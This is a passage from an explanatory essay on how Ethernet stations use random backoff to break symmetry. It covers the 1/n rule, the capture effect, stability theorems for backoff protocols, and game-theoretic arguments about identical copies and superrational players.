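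A station has a deterministic agent function once it has picked its table, but not if it draws numbers as it goes. An observer couldn't tell the two cases apart from a single contest. An experimenter would have to return the station to an earlier state and run it again, and the result would depend on whether that state came before or after it picked the table.

### What a unique address settles

An obvious objection to the induction proof is that no two Ethernet stations start in the same condition, because each has a 48-bit address from its manufacturer that is meant to be unique.

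The objection is correct, and a deterministic rule can make use of it. Suppose that after its *n*th collision a station reads the next *n* bits of its 48-bit address and uses them as its wait. The first nine waits use 45 bits, and the tenth uses the remaining three. Since any two addresses differ in at least one bit, two stations with equal collision counts must choose different waits by the tenth retry, which the random rule can't guarantee. Two Ethernet stations can therefore separate without chance, as long as they differ in some way and follow a rule that uses the difference.

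But a station's address stays the same, so under this rule two stations would repeat the same sequence of waits each time they competed, and the same station would always win. Half of an Ethernet address is usually a manufacturer's code, and if the rule read that half first, two cards of the same make would choose equal waits six times in a row. If someone copied a virtual machine along with its address, the original and the copy would choose equal waits every time and keep colliding.

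Engineers have often used addresses to produce different random sequences instead. Dobyns (1994), in a proposal to the IEEE group working on wireless networks, recommended using the station's unique address with its random number generator. A similar problem arises when computers assign themselves internet addresses without a central server. Cheshire's early draft of the rules for this has each computer pick at random from 65,024 addresses, and suggests using the computer's Ethernet address as the seed so that different computers don't generate the same sequence. The draft warns against using the clock, which makes sense because computers that all start up after a power cut may read the same time.

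Seeding by hardware address can also serve to make a computer usually pick the same internet address each time it starts. *Change automatic address assignment to use hardware address*, a revision to the ReactOS operating system (Poussineau, 2021), cites the final version of these rules, Cheshire's *RFC 3927*, which gives this reason. The designers wanted a choice that varies between machines but not between starts, and a fixed seed provides it.

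Two stations with different seeds will still draw the same first wait about half the time, as they would if they flipped coins.

Commenters on *Worse Than Random* debated a similar case, in which many agents search for the solution to the same problem without being able to communicate or knowing how many others there are. One commenter suggested that each agent start at a random place to avoid repeating the others' work. Another replied that each agent should get its starting place by taking something only it has, such as an ID number or a memory, and putting it through a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles data into a number. This commenter argued that the agents must differ in some way, because otherwise it would be unclear in what sense there were several of them.

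Others objected that the output of a good hash function is as good as random, so two searchers would start at the same place just as often. The second commenter answered that a one-to-one match between identities and starting places would prevent any two searchers from starting at the same place. But agents who have never communicated don't know which of their features is unique. And if there are only 20 starting places, that number determines how often searchers coincide, whatever hash they use.

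Both sides are partly right about the stations. Ethernet designers know that each station's address is unique because manufacturers get their codes from a common registry, so the coordination took place before any station was switched on. But there are 2⁴⁸ possible addresses and only two possible first waits, so if each station chooses its wait using only its own address, at least about half of all pairs will have the same first wait. Using addresses can guarantee that the contest ends, but averaged over all pairs, it can't do better than a coin flip at the first retry. Stations that knew each other's addresses could do better by taking turns in order of address, as they do in some protocols.

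The second commenter also claimed that two identical agents in identical environments cannot avoid each other's work, and counted any random number generator, even a flickering light, as a difference in the environment. This treats random bits as percepts. On that view, a coin and an address both distinguish the agents, but the coin supplies a new difference each time.

A later comment on *Worse Than Random* describes a case in which the agents have no address to tell them apart. A powerful being makes a copy of you and asks each of you to name zero or one. You each get $10 unless you name the same number, and neither of you knows which copy you are. Always choosing the same number loses, because your copy does the same, but if you each toss a coin, you win half the time. The copies are two agents because they are in different places, but this helps only if they can perceive the difference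 and have a rule that turns it into different numbers.

### Random policies and random environments

An agent that acts at random is different from an agent in a random environment. Russell and Norvig call an environment deterministic if its current state and the agent's action determine its next state, ignoring any uncertainty that comes purely from what other agents do. A cable without electrical noise is deterministic by this definition, even though neither station can predict what the other will do.

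An exercise in their textbook asks whether an agent that chooses uniformly at random among its actions could be rational in some deterministic environment. It could if all its actions were equally good, as they are for the donkey between two bales of hay. The stations are a better example. The cable is deterministic, and after the first collision each station chooses uniformly between two waits. If each chooses the first wait with probability *q*, they choose different waits with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is highest at *q* = 1/2, so no other policy that both stations could share does as well at that retry.

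The reverse case is a deterministic agent in an environment that is random from its point of view. Suppose station A always waits zero slots, while station B draws zero or one at random. Their waits differ half the time, just as they do when both stations draw. Only one station needs to draw, and the standard has both do so only because it gives them the same rule. A's results vary with B's draws, but A's policy is fixed. Russell and Norvig's test of repeated trials distinguishes the two stations, because after the same percept history A always chooses the same wait and B doesn't.

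A collision delays both stations, so their situation is partly cooperative, like that of taxi drivers trying not to crash. If one station could predict the other's wait, it could choose a different one, and both frames would get through sooner. The stations therefore don't randomise for the reason Russell and Norvig give for randomising among other agents, which is that it "avoids the pitfalls of predictability" in some competitive environments.

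## Many Ethernet stations on one cable

After two stations collide, each can send in the next slot with probability 1/2, and half the time exactly one sends and gets through. If a hundred stations do the same, about fifty will send at once, and the chance that exactly one does is 8 × 10⁻²⁹. Random choice lets the stations act differently, but the probabilities must also suit the number of stations competing, which is information that no station has.

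### How often each station should send

Suppose *n* stations each have a frame waiting, and each sends in the current slot with probability *p*, independently of the others. A particular station gets the cable if it sends and the other *n* − 1 stay silent, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* stations could be the one that succeeds, so the chance that some frame gets through is

*S*(*p*) = *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

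With two stations this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the same formula as for the first retry after a collision. The slope of *S* is

*S*′(*p*) = *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻²(1 − *np*),

which is positive when *p* is below 1/*n* and negative when it is above. The best probability is therefore *p* = 1/*n*, so that the stations make one attempt per slot between them on average. The chance of success is then (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. This is 0.5 for two stations, 0.44 for three and 0.39 for ten, and it approaches 1/*e*, or about 0.37, as *n* grows. A large crowd that randomises as well as it can still leaves 37 per cent of slots empty and loses another 26 per cent to collisions.

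The chance that exactly one station sends falls away from this maximum as follows.

| Stations waiting | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 1/10 | *p* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.0003 | 0.37 |

Sending too often is much worse than sending too rarely. Ten stations that send a tenth as often as they should still succeed in 9 per cent of slots, while a hundred stations that send ten times too often succeed in 0.03 per cent.

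The 1/*n* rule is best only for stations that ignore what happened in earlier slots. Molle (1994), in *A New Binary Logarithmic Arbitration Method for Ethernet*, gives an example with three stations. If each sends with probability 1/3, the chance of success is 4/9 in every slot, regardless of earlier failures. If instead only the stations that stayed silent during a collision may use the next slot, the chance of success in that slot rises to 6/7, because six in seven collisions involve exactly two stations and leave the third to send alone. The first random draw gives the stations different percept histories, which a deterministic rule can then use. According to Molle, rules of this kind can succeed in about 49 per cent of slots when there are many stations, compared with 37 per cent for the 1/*n* rule.

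### What contention costs

Metcalfe and Boggs used the 1/*n* rule to estimate how efficiently a busy Ethernet uses its cable. In their model, *n* stations always have something to send, so the cable alternates between carrying a frame and waiting for the stations to settle who goes next. Each slot of contention ends in success with probability *A* = (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average number of wasted slots before a success is

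*W* = (1 − *A*)/*A*.

A slot is 512 bit times, so if a frame has *P* bits, the share of time that a 10 Mb/s Ethernet spends carrying frames is

*E* = *P* / (*P* + 512*W*).

With many stations, *A* is close to 1/*e*, so *W* is about *e* − 1, or 1.72 slots, which is the time it takes to send 880 bits. The longest standard frame has 1,518 bytes, or 12,144 bits, so its efficiency is 12,144/13,024, or 93 per cent. The shortest has 64 bytes, or 512 bits, and lasts exactly one slot, so its efficiency is 512/1,392, or 37 per cent.

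Long frames do so much better because stations stop sending as soon as they detect a collision, so each collision wastes about one slot regardless of frame length. If stations sent colliding frames in full, longer frames would waste more time per collision.

The model takes for granted that each station sends with probability 1/*n*. Real stations can only approximate this, because they have to guess *n*.

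### From ALOHA to doubling

Metcalfe and Boggs took the idea of retransmitting after a collision from ALOHA, a radio network at the University of Hawaii that linked terminals on several islands to a central computer. The terminals did not listen before sending or watch for collisions while sending. A frame got through only if no other terminal started sending during it or within one frame's length before it. Dordal's textbook on computer networks shows that if terminals start an average of *G* frames in the time one frame takes, the throughput is *Ge*^(−2*G*), which is at most 1/(2*e*), or about 18 per cent. A later version, slotted ALOHA, let terminals start only at fixed moments. This halved the time in which another frame could cause a collision and raised the limit to 1/*e*.

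These calculations leave out how long a terminal should wait after a collision. Lam, who worked on the problem, dates the first backoff rule to 1973 in the short history *Adaptive Backoff Algorithms for Multiple Access*. Under that rule, a terminal chose its wait at random from a window of fixed size. In Lam's simulations, terminals produced 0.35 new frames per slot, slightly below the theoretical limit of 0.37, and throughput soon collapsed to zero.

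The success formula explains the collapse. Suppose each waiting terminal sends with probability 1/20 and 0.3 new frames arrive per slot. When 20 terminals are waiting, 38 per cent of slots succeed, so the backlog tends to shrink. But if a run of bad luck pushes the backlog above about 35, fewer than 30 per cent of slots succeed and the backlog tends to grow. With 100 terminals waiting, only 3 per cent succeed. Because the sending probability is fixed, the system can then recover only by luck, which becomes less likely as the backlog grows.

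Lam therefore proposed windows that grow with the number of times a frame has collided. Ethernet's rule, which doubles the window after each collision, is a special case.

Doubling the window is a way of estimating *n*. A station that draws its wait from a window of *w* slots sends in roughly one of every *w* slots, which is about right if *w* stations are competing. One collision with a small window may be bad luck, but several in a row suggest that the cable is crowded. Metcalfe and Boggs therefore call a station's stored number a "load estimate".

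With 100 stations competing, seven doublings bring the window to 128. The estimate only has to be roughly right, because a large crowd of stations still succeeds in 30 per cent of slots if they send half as often as they should, and in 27 per cent if they send twice as often. A window that grew by one slot per collision would need about a hundred collisions to reach the right size. *Measured Capacity of an Ethernet* (Boggs, Mogul and Kent, 1988) describes this linear growth as a design fault. A station with the fault gets better service while the cable is quiet, but can make the network useless for everyone when the cable is busy.

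However, the total time that doubling takes grows in proportion to *n*. A station needs only seven guesses to reach 128, but each guess takes about twice as long as the one before. Molle calculated that if *n* stations all start sending at the same moment, the first frame gets through after about 2*n*/9 slots on average, which is 22 slots for 100 stations and 222 for 1,000.

The limits in the standard cause a different problem. The window stops growing at 1,024 slots, and a station that gives up on a frame starts the next one with a small window. Molle calculated that a station whose attempts all fail makes one attempt every 225 slots on average. If more than 225 such stations are trying, they make more than one attempt per slot on average, however long they have been failing. With 1,024 stations, the most the standard allows, there would be about 4.6 attempts per slot, and the success formula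 gives a 5 per cent chance that a slot contains exactly one. In Molle's simulations of overloaded networks with hundreds of stations, most frames failed all 16 times.

### Capture

Estimating *n* separately at each station also makes the rule unfair for short periods. Suppose stations A and B both have long queues of frames. They collide, and A wins the first contest. When A's frame ends, A has a new frame ready and B still has its old one, so both send and collide again. A draws 0 or 1 because this is the first collision for its new frame, while B draws a number from 0 to 3 because its frame has now collided twice. There are eight equally likely pairs of draws.

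| | B draws 0 | B draws 1 | B draws 2 | B draws 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A draws 0** | tie | A wins | A wins | A wins |
| **A draws 1** | B wins | tie | A wins | A wins |

A wins with probability 5/8 and B with probability 1/8. They tie with probability 1/4, after which A draws from four numbers and B from eight, so A is still more likely to win.

If A wins again, its next frame starts with a window of two while B's window grows to eight. A's chance of winning is then 13/16 and B's is 1/16. Each further loss halves B's chance, until its window reaches 1,024. Multiplying A's chances together gives it a better than 40 per cent chance, after its first win, of winning every contest outright until B gives up on its frame. B then starts its next frame with a small window and may take over the cable itself.

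Engineers call this the *capture effect*. Both stations follow the same policy, and over a long period neither has an advantage. But their first random draws gave them different percept histories, and the policy assigns different action probabilities to those histories. Both face the same number of competitors, but A resets its estimate of that number after every success, while B keeps raising its own.

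Molle simulated pairs of stations that could start a new frame immediately after the last. One station sent an average of 116 frames of 1,536 bytes in a row before the other got a turn. With 64-byte frames, the average run was 2,358 frames and the longest was 6,010. In both cases the average run lasted about 0.15 seconds, which makes sense because the losing station's waits don't depend on frame length. With eight stations, the average run fell to 19 long frames or 251 short ones.

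Capture's one benefit is higher efficiency, because a station that sends several frames after each contest spreads the time spent on that contest over all of them. Molle's extension of the efficiency formula gives 64-byte frames an efficiency of 37 per cent when sent singly, 54 per cent in runs of two and 90 per cent in runs of 16. But capture also makes delay very uneven. The station with the fewest collisions usually goes next, which tends to put the newest frame first. Molle cites an older result in queueing theory that serving the last arrival first makes waiting times as variable as possible.

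Under Ethernet's rule, a station counts only its own collisions. Molle's remedy was for waiting stations to count the collisions they hear as well. When a waiting station hears others collide, it abandons its current wait, adds one to its count and draws a new wait. All the waiting stations then have the same count, so none falls behind. They also adapt faster, because the window reaches the right size after about log₂ *n* collisions, with no long waits between them. A station that wins may send a burst of frames, but only for a limited time before it has to compete again.

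The stations in this scheme still choose their waits at random, and only the evidence they use to set the probabilities changes. Dordal notes that the designers of 100 Mb/s Ethernet considered the scheme but chose links with a separate line in each direction, where collisions can't happen.

### Measurements of real Ethernets

Many people in the 1980s believed that an Ethernet became saturated at 37 per cent of its capacity. Boggs and colleagues attributed this belief to a misreading of theoretical studies, which gave 37 per cent as the worst case. They tested the belief on a real network by connecting 24 computers to 3,000 feet of cable and having each produce fixed-length frames as fast as it could.

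With 24 stations sending 1,536-byte frames, the stations took about 31 milliseconds to send one frame each. Without collisions they would have taken 30 milliseconds, so the network was about 97 per cent efficient. For the shortest frames the efficiency fell to about 85 per cent, still far above 37 per cent. The average delay rose steadily with the number of stations.

The result for long frames is close to the 93 per cent that the simple model predicts. The result for short frames is higher than the model predicts, partly because Boggs and colleagues counted 24 bytes of overhead per frame as useful traffic. Molle calculated that excluding this overhead would reduce their figure for ten stations sending 64-byte frames from about 9.2 to 6.5 Mb/s. The cable was also much shorter than the maximum the standard allows, so stations detected collisions sooner.

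Capture probably accounts for much of the rest. These computers needed about two slots to prepare for the next frame, so none of them could hold the cable alone. But when Molle recreated the experiment in a simulation, the same two stations often took turns while the others waited a long time. With 64-byte frames, usually three stations took turns. Recent senders were about 100 times more likely than the others to send the next frame. Although 24 stations had frames to send, only a few were competing at any moment, so the high throughput partly resulted from the unfairness.

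Boggs and colleagues noticed that when three stations competed, one often kept giving way to the other two. In *Retrospective on "Measured Capacity of an Ethernet"* (2019), Mogul and Kantarjiev (who published as Kent in 1988) write that this may have been the capture effect, which Ramakrishnan and Yang identified in 1994. Understanding it earlier would have saved their employer the cost of redesigning a network chip.

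Few networks were ever as busy as the one in the experiment. Boggs and colleagues estimated typical loads at well below half of capacity and often near 5 per cent. Molle monitored a server on a working Ethernet for several weeks and found that 94 per cent of the 21.7 million frames it sent met no collision. Delays varied widely among the frames that did collide. One in ten waited at least 1.5 milliseconds, one in a hundred at least 50 milliseconds, and one in a thousand at least 200 milliseconds.

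### Whether the backlog can grow for ever

Ten-second tests can't show whether a network would eventually become overloaded. Mathematicians call a backoff rule *stable* at a given arrival rate if a network that starts empty is certain to become empty again, and the expected time until it does is finite. Under an unstable rule, a backlog of frames builds up. Whether a rule is stable depends heavily on the model of where frames come from.

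In a model by Frank Kelly, every new frame belongs to a new station. The number of new frames in each slot is random, with an average of λ. A station whose frame has collided *k* times sends it in each slot with probability *p*ₖ, and the frame gets through if no other station sends in that slot. For doubling, *p*ₖ = 2⁻ᵏ. Stations never give up, and they learn only whether their own attempts succeeded. The model fits a public service whose users come and go.

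Other models have a fixed number *N* of stations, and each station queues its frames and tries to send only the first one in the queue. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2022) compare results for both kinds of model in *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates*.

| Rule | A new station for every frame | *N* stations with queues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sending probability | Unstable at every arrival rate | Stable below 1/*e* for large *N*, if stations send with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number with frames waiting |
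| Waits that grow as a power of the number of collisions, such as its square | Unstable at every arrival rate | Stable at every rate below 1 |
| Waits that double | Unstable at every arrival rate | Stable at low rates, unstable at high ones |

Johan Håstad, Tom Leighton and Brian Rogoff proved that polynomial backoff, the rule in the second row, is stable for stations with queues. It is the best of the three rules in that model, but in Kelly's model it lets only finitely many frames through, ever. A likely reason is that when *N* is fixed, at most *N* frames can compete at once, so even a slow increase in the waits is eventually enough, whereas Kelly's model has no limit on the number of competing frames.

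David Aldous proved in 1987 that doubling is unstable in Kelly's model at every positive arrival rate. We can see why if we sort the waiting frames into bins by how many times they have collided. A frame in bin *k* sends with probability 2⁻ᵏ per slot, so it stays there for 2ᵏ slots on average. If every attempt failed, an average of λ frames would enter the first bin in each slot, and once a bin had filled up, an average of λ frames per slot would leave it for the next. Frames leave a bin only by attempting to send, so every full bin would add λ attempts per slot, however rarely each of its frames sends.

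Bin *k* takes roughly 2ᵏ slots to fill. After *t* slots, about log₂ *t* bins are full, so the stations make about λ log₂ *t* attempts per slot, and this number keeps growing. If the average number of attempts is *x*, the chance that exactly one station sends is roughly *xe*⁻ˣ, which falls towards zero as *x* grows. The assumption that every attempt fails therefore becomes more accurate over time. An unlucky burst of arrivals can start this process on an empty network, and Aldous showed that it then has a positive chance of never ending. The expected time until the network is empty again is therefore infinite.

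A rule that backs off too slowly jams the channel, but making the waits grow faster than by doubling can leave a few frames waiting so long that the average delay is infinite. Each time a station resends an old frame, there is some chance *c* that a newly arrived frame is sent in the same slot, so a frame collides at least *j* times with probability at least *c*ʲ. If the wait after *j* collisions is longer than (1/*c*)ʲ slots, the wait multiplied by this probability is more than one slot, so each such *j* adds at least one slot to the expected delay. When this happens for infinitely many values of *j*, the expected delay is infinite.

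Aldous conjectured that, in Kelly's model, no choice of the probabilities *p*ₖ makes a backoff protocol stable at any positive arrival rate. The hard cases were irregular rules that mix frequent attempts with occasional very long waits. Under some of these, the channel repeatedly falls almost silent, and Aldous's argument fails because frames can get through during the quiet periods. Goldberg and Lapinskas proved the conjecture for all other rules in 2022. *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2026) then proved it in full.

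The new proof relies on the bins with the longest waits. Even when the other bins have nearly emptied, stations occasionally send frames from these slow bins for a very long time. For many irregular rules, these transmissions cause enough collisions among new arrivals to refill the faster bins before many frames get through, so each quiet period ends with the next bin a little fuller. Some rules have too few slow bins for this argument, and the proof treats them separately.

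The theorem doesn't apply to working Ethernets because they differ from Kelly's model. Each has a limited number of stations, and each station tries to send only one frame at a time while the rest of its queue waits in memory, where it can't cause collisions. On most networks, software also slows down the programs producing the data when the queues get long. A station discards a frame after 16 failed attempts, which take about 3,600 slots on average, or a fifth of a second, so an overloaded Ethernet loses frames instead of accumulating them indefinitely.

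The instability would also take a long time to appear. If λ is 0.1, successes fall below arrivals only when the stations make about 3.6 attempts per slot, which requires about 36 full bins. By the same rough estimate, the last of these bins takes about 2³⁵ slots to fill, or nearly three weeks on a 10 Mb/s Ethernet. A frame on a real Ethernet never gets beyond its sixteenth attempt.

### When all the frames arrive at once

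Stability concerns traffic that arrives steadily for ever, but real traffic often comes in bursts. Another test of a backoff rule is therefore how long it takes to clear *n* frames that all arrive at once. In *Adversarial Analyses of Window Backoff Strategies for Simple Multiple-Access Channels*, Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues studied rules under which each frame makes one attempt per window, in a randomly chosen slot. Their results include the following, with constant factors left out.

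| Size of successive windows | Time to clear *n* frames |
|---|---|
| Doubles | *n* log *n* |
| Quadruples | *n* (log *n*)² |
| Grows as the square of the number of attempts | (*n*/log *n*)^(3/2) |
| Stays fixed at a suitable multiple of *n* | *n* log log *n* |
| Rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern | *n* |

No rule can take less time than *n* slots, because only one frame can get through per slot.

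The logarithms come from the last few frames. Suppose the window has reached a size several times *n*. If a fraction *f* of the frames is still waiting, each of them has a chance of roughly *f* or less of colliding in the next window, so the fraction left afterwards is about *f*². Repeated squaring shrinks the fraction so quickly that all the remaining frames get through in about log log *n* windows. But the windows keep growing in the meantime. Doubling log log *n* times (with logarithms to base 2) multiplies the window by log *n*, so the last window has about *n* log *n* slots. Quadrupling the same number of times multiplies it by (log *n*)².

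These last windows are far too large for the few frames that remain. The best sending probability is one divided by the number of competitors, so as frames get through, the remaining stations should send more often. Ethernet's rule only lowers a frame's sending probability until the station gives up. The sawtooth rule raises it again from time to time, so it clears the burst in a time proportional to *n*.

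A rule that works well for a single burst may not work well for a stream of them. Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues also considered an adversary who decides when frames arrive but can send only a limited number in any period of a given length. For every positive arrival rate, if the period is long enough, some pattern of arrivals reduces the throughput of doubling to zero. The rules that clear a single burst faster than doubling does can sustain only lower arrival rates.

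Bender, Fineman and colleagues found a way to handle both in *How to Scale Exponential Backoff* (2014). Stations that are already competing send a busy signal from time to time, and a station with a new frame listens and stays out until it finds a slot without the signal. Once a station has joined, it sends its frame with probability 1/(2*s*) in its *s*th slot, so it backs off much as it would under doubling. If at least 15/16 of the slots since it joined have been empty, it has probably backed off too far, so it drops out and starts again. On average, at most a constant fraction of slots is wasted, even if an adversary chooses when the frames arrive, and the average number of attempts per frame grows only as (log *n*)². Unlike the stations in Kelly's model, these have to listen to the channel the whole time they wait.

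## Who has reason to follow the random rule: designers, identical copies and selfish stations

After stations A and B collide, suppose B will send in the next slot with probability *q*. If A sends with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one of them sends is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*).

For any fixed *q* this is a straight line in *p*, so it is highest at one end. If *q* is below 1/2, A should always send, and if *q* is above 1/2, A should always stay silent. If *q* is exactly 1/2, the chance of success is 1/2 whatever A does. A therefore always has a deterministic *best reply*, meaning a policy that does best for A given B's policy.

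This is the convexity argument applied to one station, and it is correct. If B tosses a coin, A gains nothing by tossing one as well. So if the random rule is rational, it must be rational from a point of view other than that of a single station taking the others' behaviour as given.

### The engineer who writes the rule

An engineer can't hold *q* fixed while choosing *p*, because both stations will run the same rule. Setting *q* equal to *p* gives 2*p*(1 − *p*), the same curve as for the first retry, with its peak at *p* = 1/2. The convexity argument doesn't apply because *p* now sets both stations' behaviour, so the graph is no longer a straight line.

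Giving A and B different policies would make success certain, but someone would have to assign the roles before the stations met. Nadav, whose thesis is about network protocols for selfish users, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each have a task to run on one of two identical machines. They only need to use different machines. In a large network, Alice and Bob have probably never met and can't agree in advance who uses which. If each picks a machine at random, they choose different ones half the time.

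*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) calculates how much a group loses without assigned roles. In its model, searchers look for a prize hidden in one of several boxes. A planner would send each searcher to a different box. If *N* searchers instead choose at random among *N* equally likely boxes, each box stays closed with probability (1 − 1/*N*)ᴺ, so two searchers open 75 per cent of the boxes on average and a large group opens about 63 per cent. For a large group, a planner therefore does better by a factor of *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58. Stations lose more than searchers because a collision destroys both frames, while two searchers who choose the same box still open it. A planner could fill every slot on the cable, but a large number of stations that all send with the same probability fill about 37 per cent at best.

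### Stations that share a goal

Whether a single station has reason to depart from the engineer's rule depends on its aim. Suppose first that all the stations share the aim of getting some frame through, no matter whose.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study teams of this kind in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022). In their main example, two identical self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The team scores 2 if the taxis pick different groups and 1 if they pick the same one. If each taxi picks the group going to work with probability *p*, the average score is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when each tosses a fair coin. If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the average score is 1.5 whatever the other does.

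The coin toss is therefore an *equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best reply to the others'. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version for games in which all players get the same payoff. If all players follow the same policy, and no small change that they all make together would raise the payoff, then no player can raise it by changing policy alone, even by a large change.

The two stations illustrate the proof. If both raise their sending probability from *p* to *p* + ε, the chance of success changes by

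2ε(1 − 2*p*) − 2ε².

The first term is twice what one station would achieve by making the change alone. The second term comes from slots in which both stations act differently, and it is negligible for small ε. So if a change by one station could help, a small enough change by both would help too, and *p* would not have been the best common policy.

This removes part of the best-reply objection, since a station that shares the engineer's goal has no reason to break the rule. But it has no reason to keep the rule either, because every other policy does equally well while its partner tosses a coin. If A drifts to sending with probability 0.6, B's best reply is to stay silent, and success rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Emmons and colleagues show that, except in some degenerate games, a best symmetric policy that involves chance cannot resist small joint changes in which the players alter their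 policies in different ways. In their tests on games with randomly drawn payoffs, the best symmetric policy they found involved chance in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the numbers of players and actions.

A pair of stations that kept adjusting their own probabilities might therefore settle into fixed roles, with one always sending first. Fixed roles would suit two stations that share a goal and are never connected to any others, but not mass-produced stations, because two that had both learned to send first would collide as soon as somebody connected them to the same cable.

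A random rule can be an equilibrium and still be a poor choice. In another version of the taxi game, each group is large enough to need both taxis, and the team scores 1 if the taxis go to the same group and 0 otherwise. Choosing by separate coin tosses is again an equilibrium, but it succeeds only half the time, whereas a shared rule of always driving home succeeds every time.

The best common policy is not always random, even when the agents would do best in different roles. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if all of them choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. If each robot chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, they would reach the better outcome only 39 per cent of the time. The best common policy is therefore always to choose *a*, whereas two colliding stations have no action that works safely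 when both choose it.

### Copies and the twenty telegrams

Identical copies of one agent share a policy because they are identical, so no engineer has to impose it. An argument is therefore useful to a copy only if it still works when all the copies act on it. In the earlier example, two copies of a person win only if one names zero and the other names one. If one copy tosses a coin, the other can skip the toss, name zero and still win half the time. But if one copy skips the toss for this reason, the other will too, and both will name zero and lose.

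Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, extends this reasoning to people who are merely similar. In the *platonia dilemma*, which first appeared in *Scientific American* in 1983, a trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. If exactly one of them replies by telegram within 48 hours, that person wins a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody wins. The players may not try to find out who the others are, and the winner must agree not to share the money with them.

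If all twenty send, they all lose, and the same is true if nobody sends. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. The chance that exactly one player sends is then

20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹ ≈ 0.38.

If all twenty players use the same sending probability, like twenty stations competing for a slot, each has at best just under a 2 per cent chance of winning, worth about $19 million on average.

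Hofstadter argues that each player should assume the others will use the same die, because reasoning works like arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, without either influencing the other. Likewise, if the players are rational, know that the others are rational, and know that the others are relying on this shared rationality too, then an argument that one player finds convincing should convince them all. Hofstadter calls such players *superrational*. Each of them asks which policy would be best if everyone followed it.

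Superrational players don't always randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. If each independently cooperates with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars. This amount increases as *p* rises to 1, so superrational players cooperate for certain.

Many people objected that a player whose roll comes up bad has no chance of winning, and so might as well send a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. A player with weak willpower can imagine a button that rolls the die and immediately either sends the telegram or doesn't, leaving no chance to interfere.

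The button would solve the problem, but the reply understates the temptation to cheat. If the other nineteen follow their dice, a player who sends regardless has a 38 per cent chance of a billion dollars, twenty times the chance of a player who follows the dice too. Redefining "decision" doesn't remove that advantage. It disappears only if the player expects the others to cheat too, which is a safe assumption about exact copies but much less safe about twenty strangers. Hofstadter's own evidence supports this. When he invited twenty friends to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another, hoping that most would see the argument for cooperating, fourteen defected and six cooperated, one of them after tossing a coin.

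Players have reason to ignore the die because only one of them can win the prize. Suppose the trillionaire instead paid all twenty players whenever exactly one telegram arrived, and nineteen players obeyed their dice. If the last player always sent a telegram, the group would succeed with probability (19/20)¹⁹. If the last player never sent one, the probability would be 19 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁸, which is the same number. Nobody would gain by cheating, in line with the theorem of Emmons and colleagues.

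### Whether the names of the actions matter

An online post, *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, illustrates an oddity in this reasoning with two games. In the first, two copies each name heads or tails and win if they name the same side. Each knows that the other will do as it does, so both can pick heads for an arbitrary reason, such as alphabetical order, and be certain of winning. In the second, they win only if they name different sides, and the best they can do is each toss a coin and win half the time.

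Yet the second game is just the first with the names of one player's actions swapped. Game theorists normally treat such a change as irrelevant, so one might expect rational players to do equally well in both games. The post accepts the reasoning in each game and concludes that a theory of rational choice for copies will be less tidy than people had hoped.

Commenters disagreed about what had gone wrong. One argued that the two games are not equivalent if the players' reasoning takes the names into account. The post's author thought that this restated the puzzle without explaining it. Another held that "what if I say heads and my copy says tails" makes no sense for copies without a source of randomness, so the first game has two winning actions and the second has two losing ones. A commenter familiar with distributed computing recognised two standard problems, agreement and symmetry breaking,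 which differ in many network models. If the copies can exchange messages and their coins are independent, each can draw a random ten-digit binary number and send it to the other, and the one with the smaller number names zero. This fails less than once in a thousand games.

Suppose an engineer crosses two wires in station B, so that it sends when its program outputs "wait" and waits when its program outputs "send". The same deterministic program will now make the two stations act differently every time. But the engineer had to pick one station to rewire, and that amounts to assigning roles. Swapping the names of the actions for only one station adds information that identical agents don't have.

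In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a symmetry as a reshuffling of the players and their actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged, and ask what players can achieve if their policies must respect it. In one example, two players each choose a colour. They get 12 points each for matching on yellow, blue or green, 10 for matching on red, and nothing for a mismatch. If nothing singles out one of the three better colours, the players must treat them alike. Choosing among them at random gives an average of only 4 points, so both should choose red.

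If we apply this test to heads and tails, the difference between the two games disappears. Swapping the names for *both* players leaves the first game unchanged, so players who can't rely on the names have to toss coins, and they match half the time. Players of the second game succeed in differing equally often. Players who can rely on the names and also know which of them is player one can win both games for certain. The chance of winning differs between the games only for players who can tell the actions apart but can't tell which player they are. This is true of two identical stations, because sending and waiting are different acts for both of them, but neither has a role.

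Chance can also help players agree. For a repeated version of the colour game, Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the players begin by choosing at random among the three better colours. After a match they keep their colour, and after a mismatch each keeps its own or switches to the other's with equal probability. They eventually match, and then get 12 points every round.

### Stations that want the cable for themselves

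Now suppose that each station cares only about its own frame. Let a success be worth 1 to the sender, waiting 0 and a collision −*c*, where *c* might stand for wasted time or battery power. If the other station sends with probability *p*, sending is worth

(1 − *p*) − *cp* = 1 − (1 + *c*)*p*

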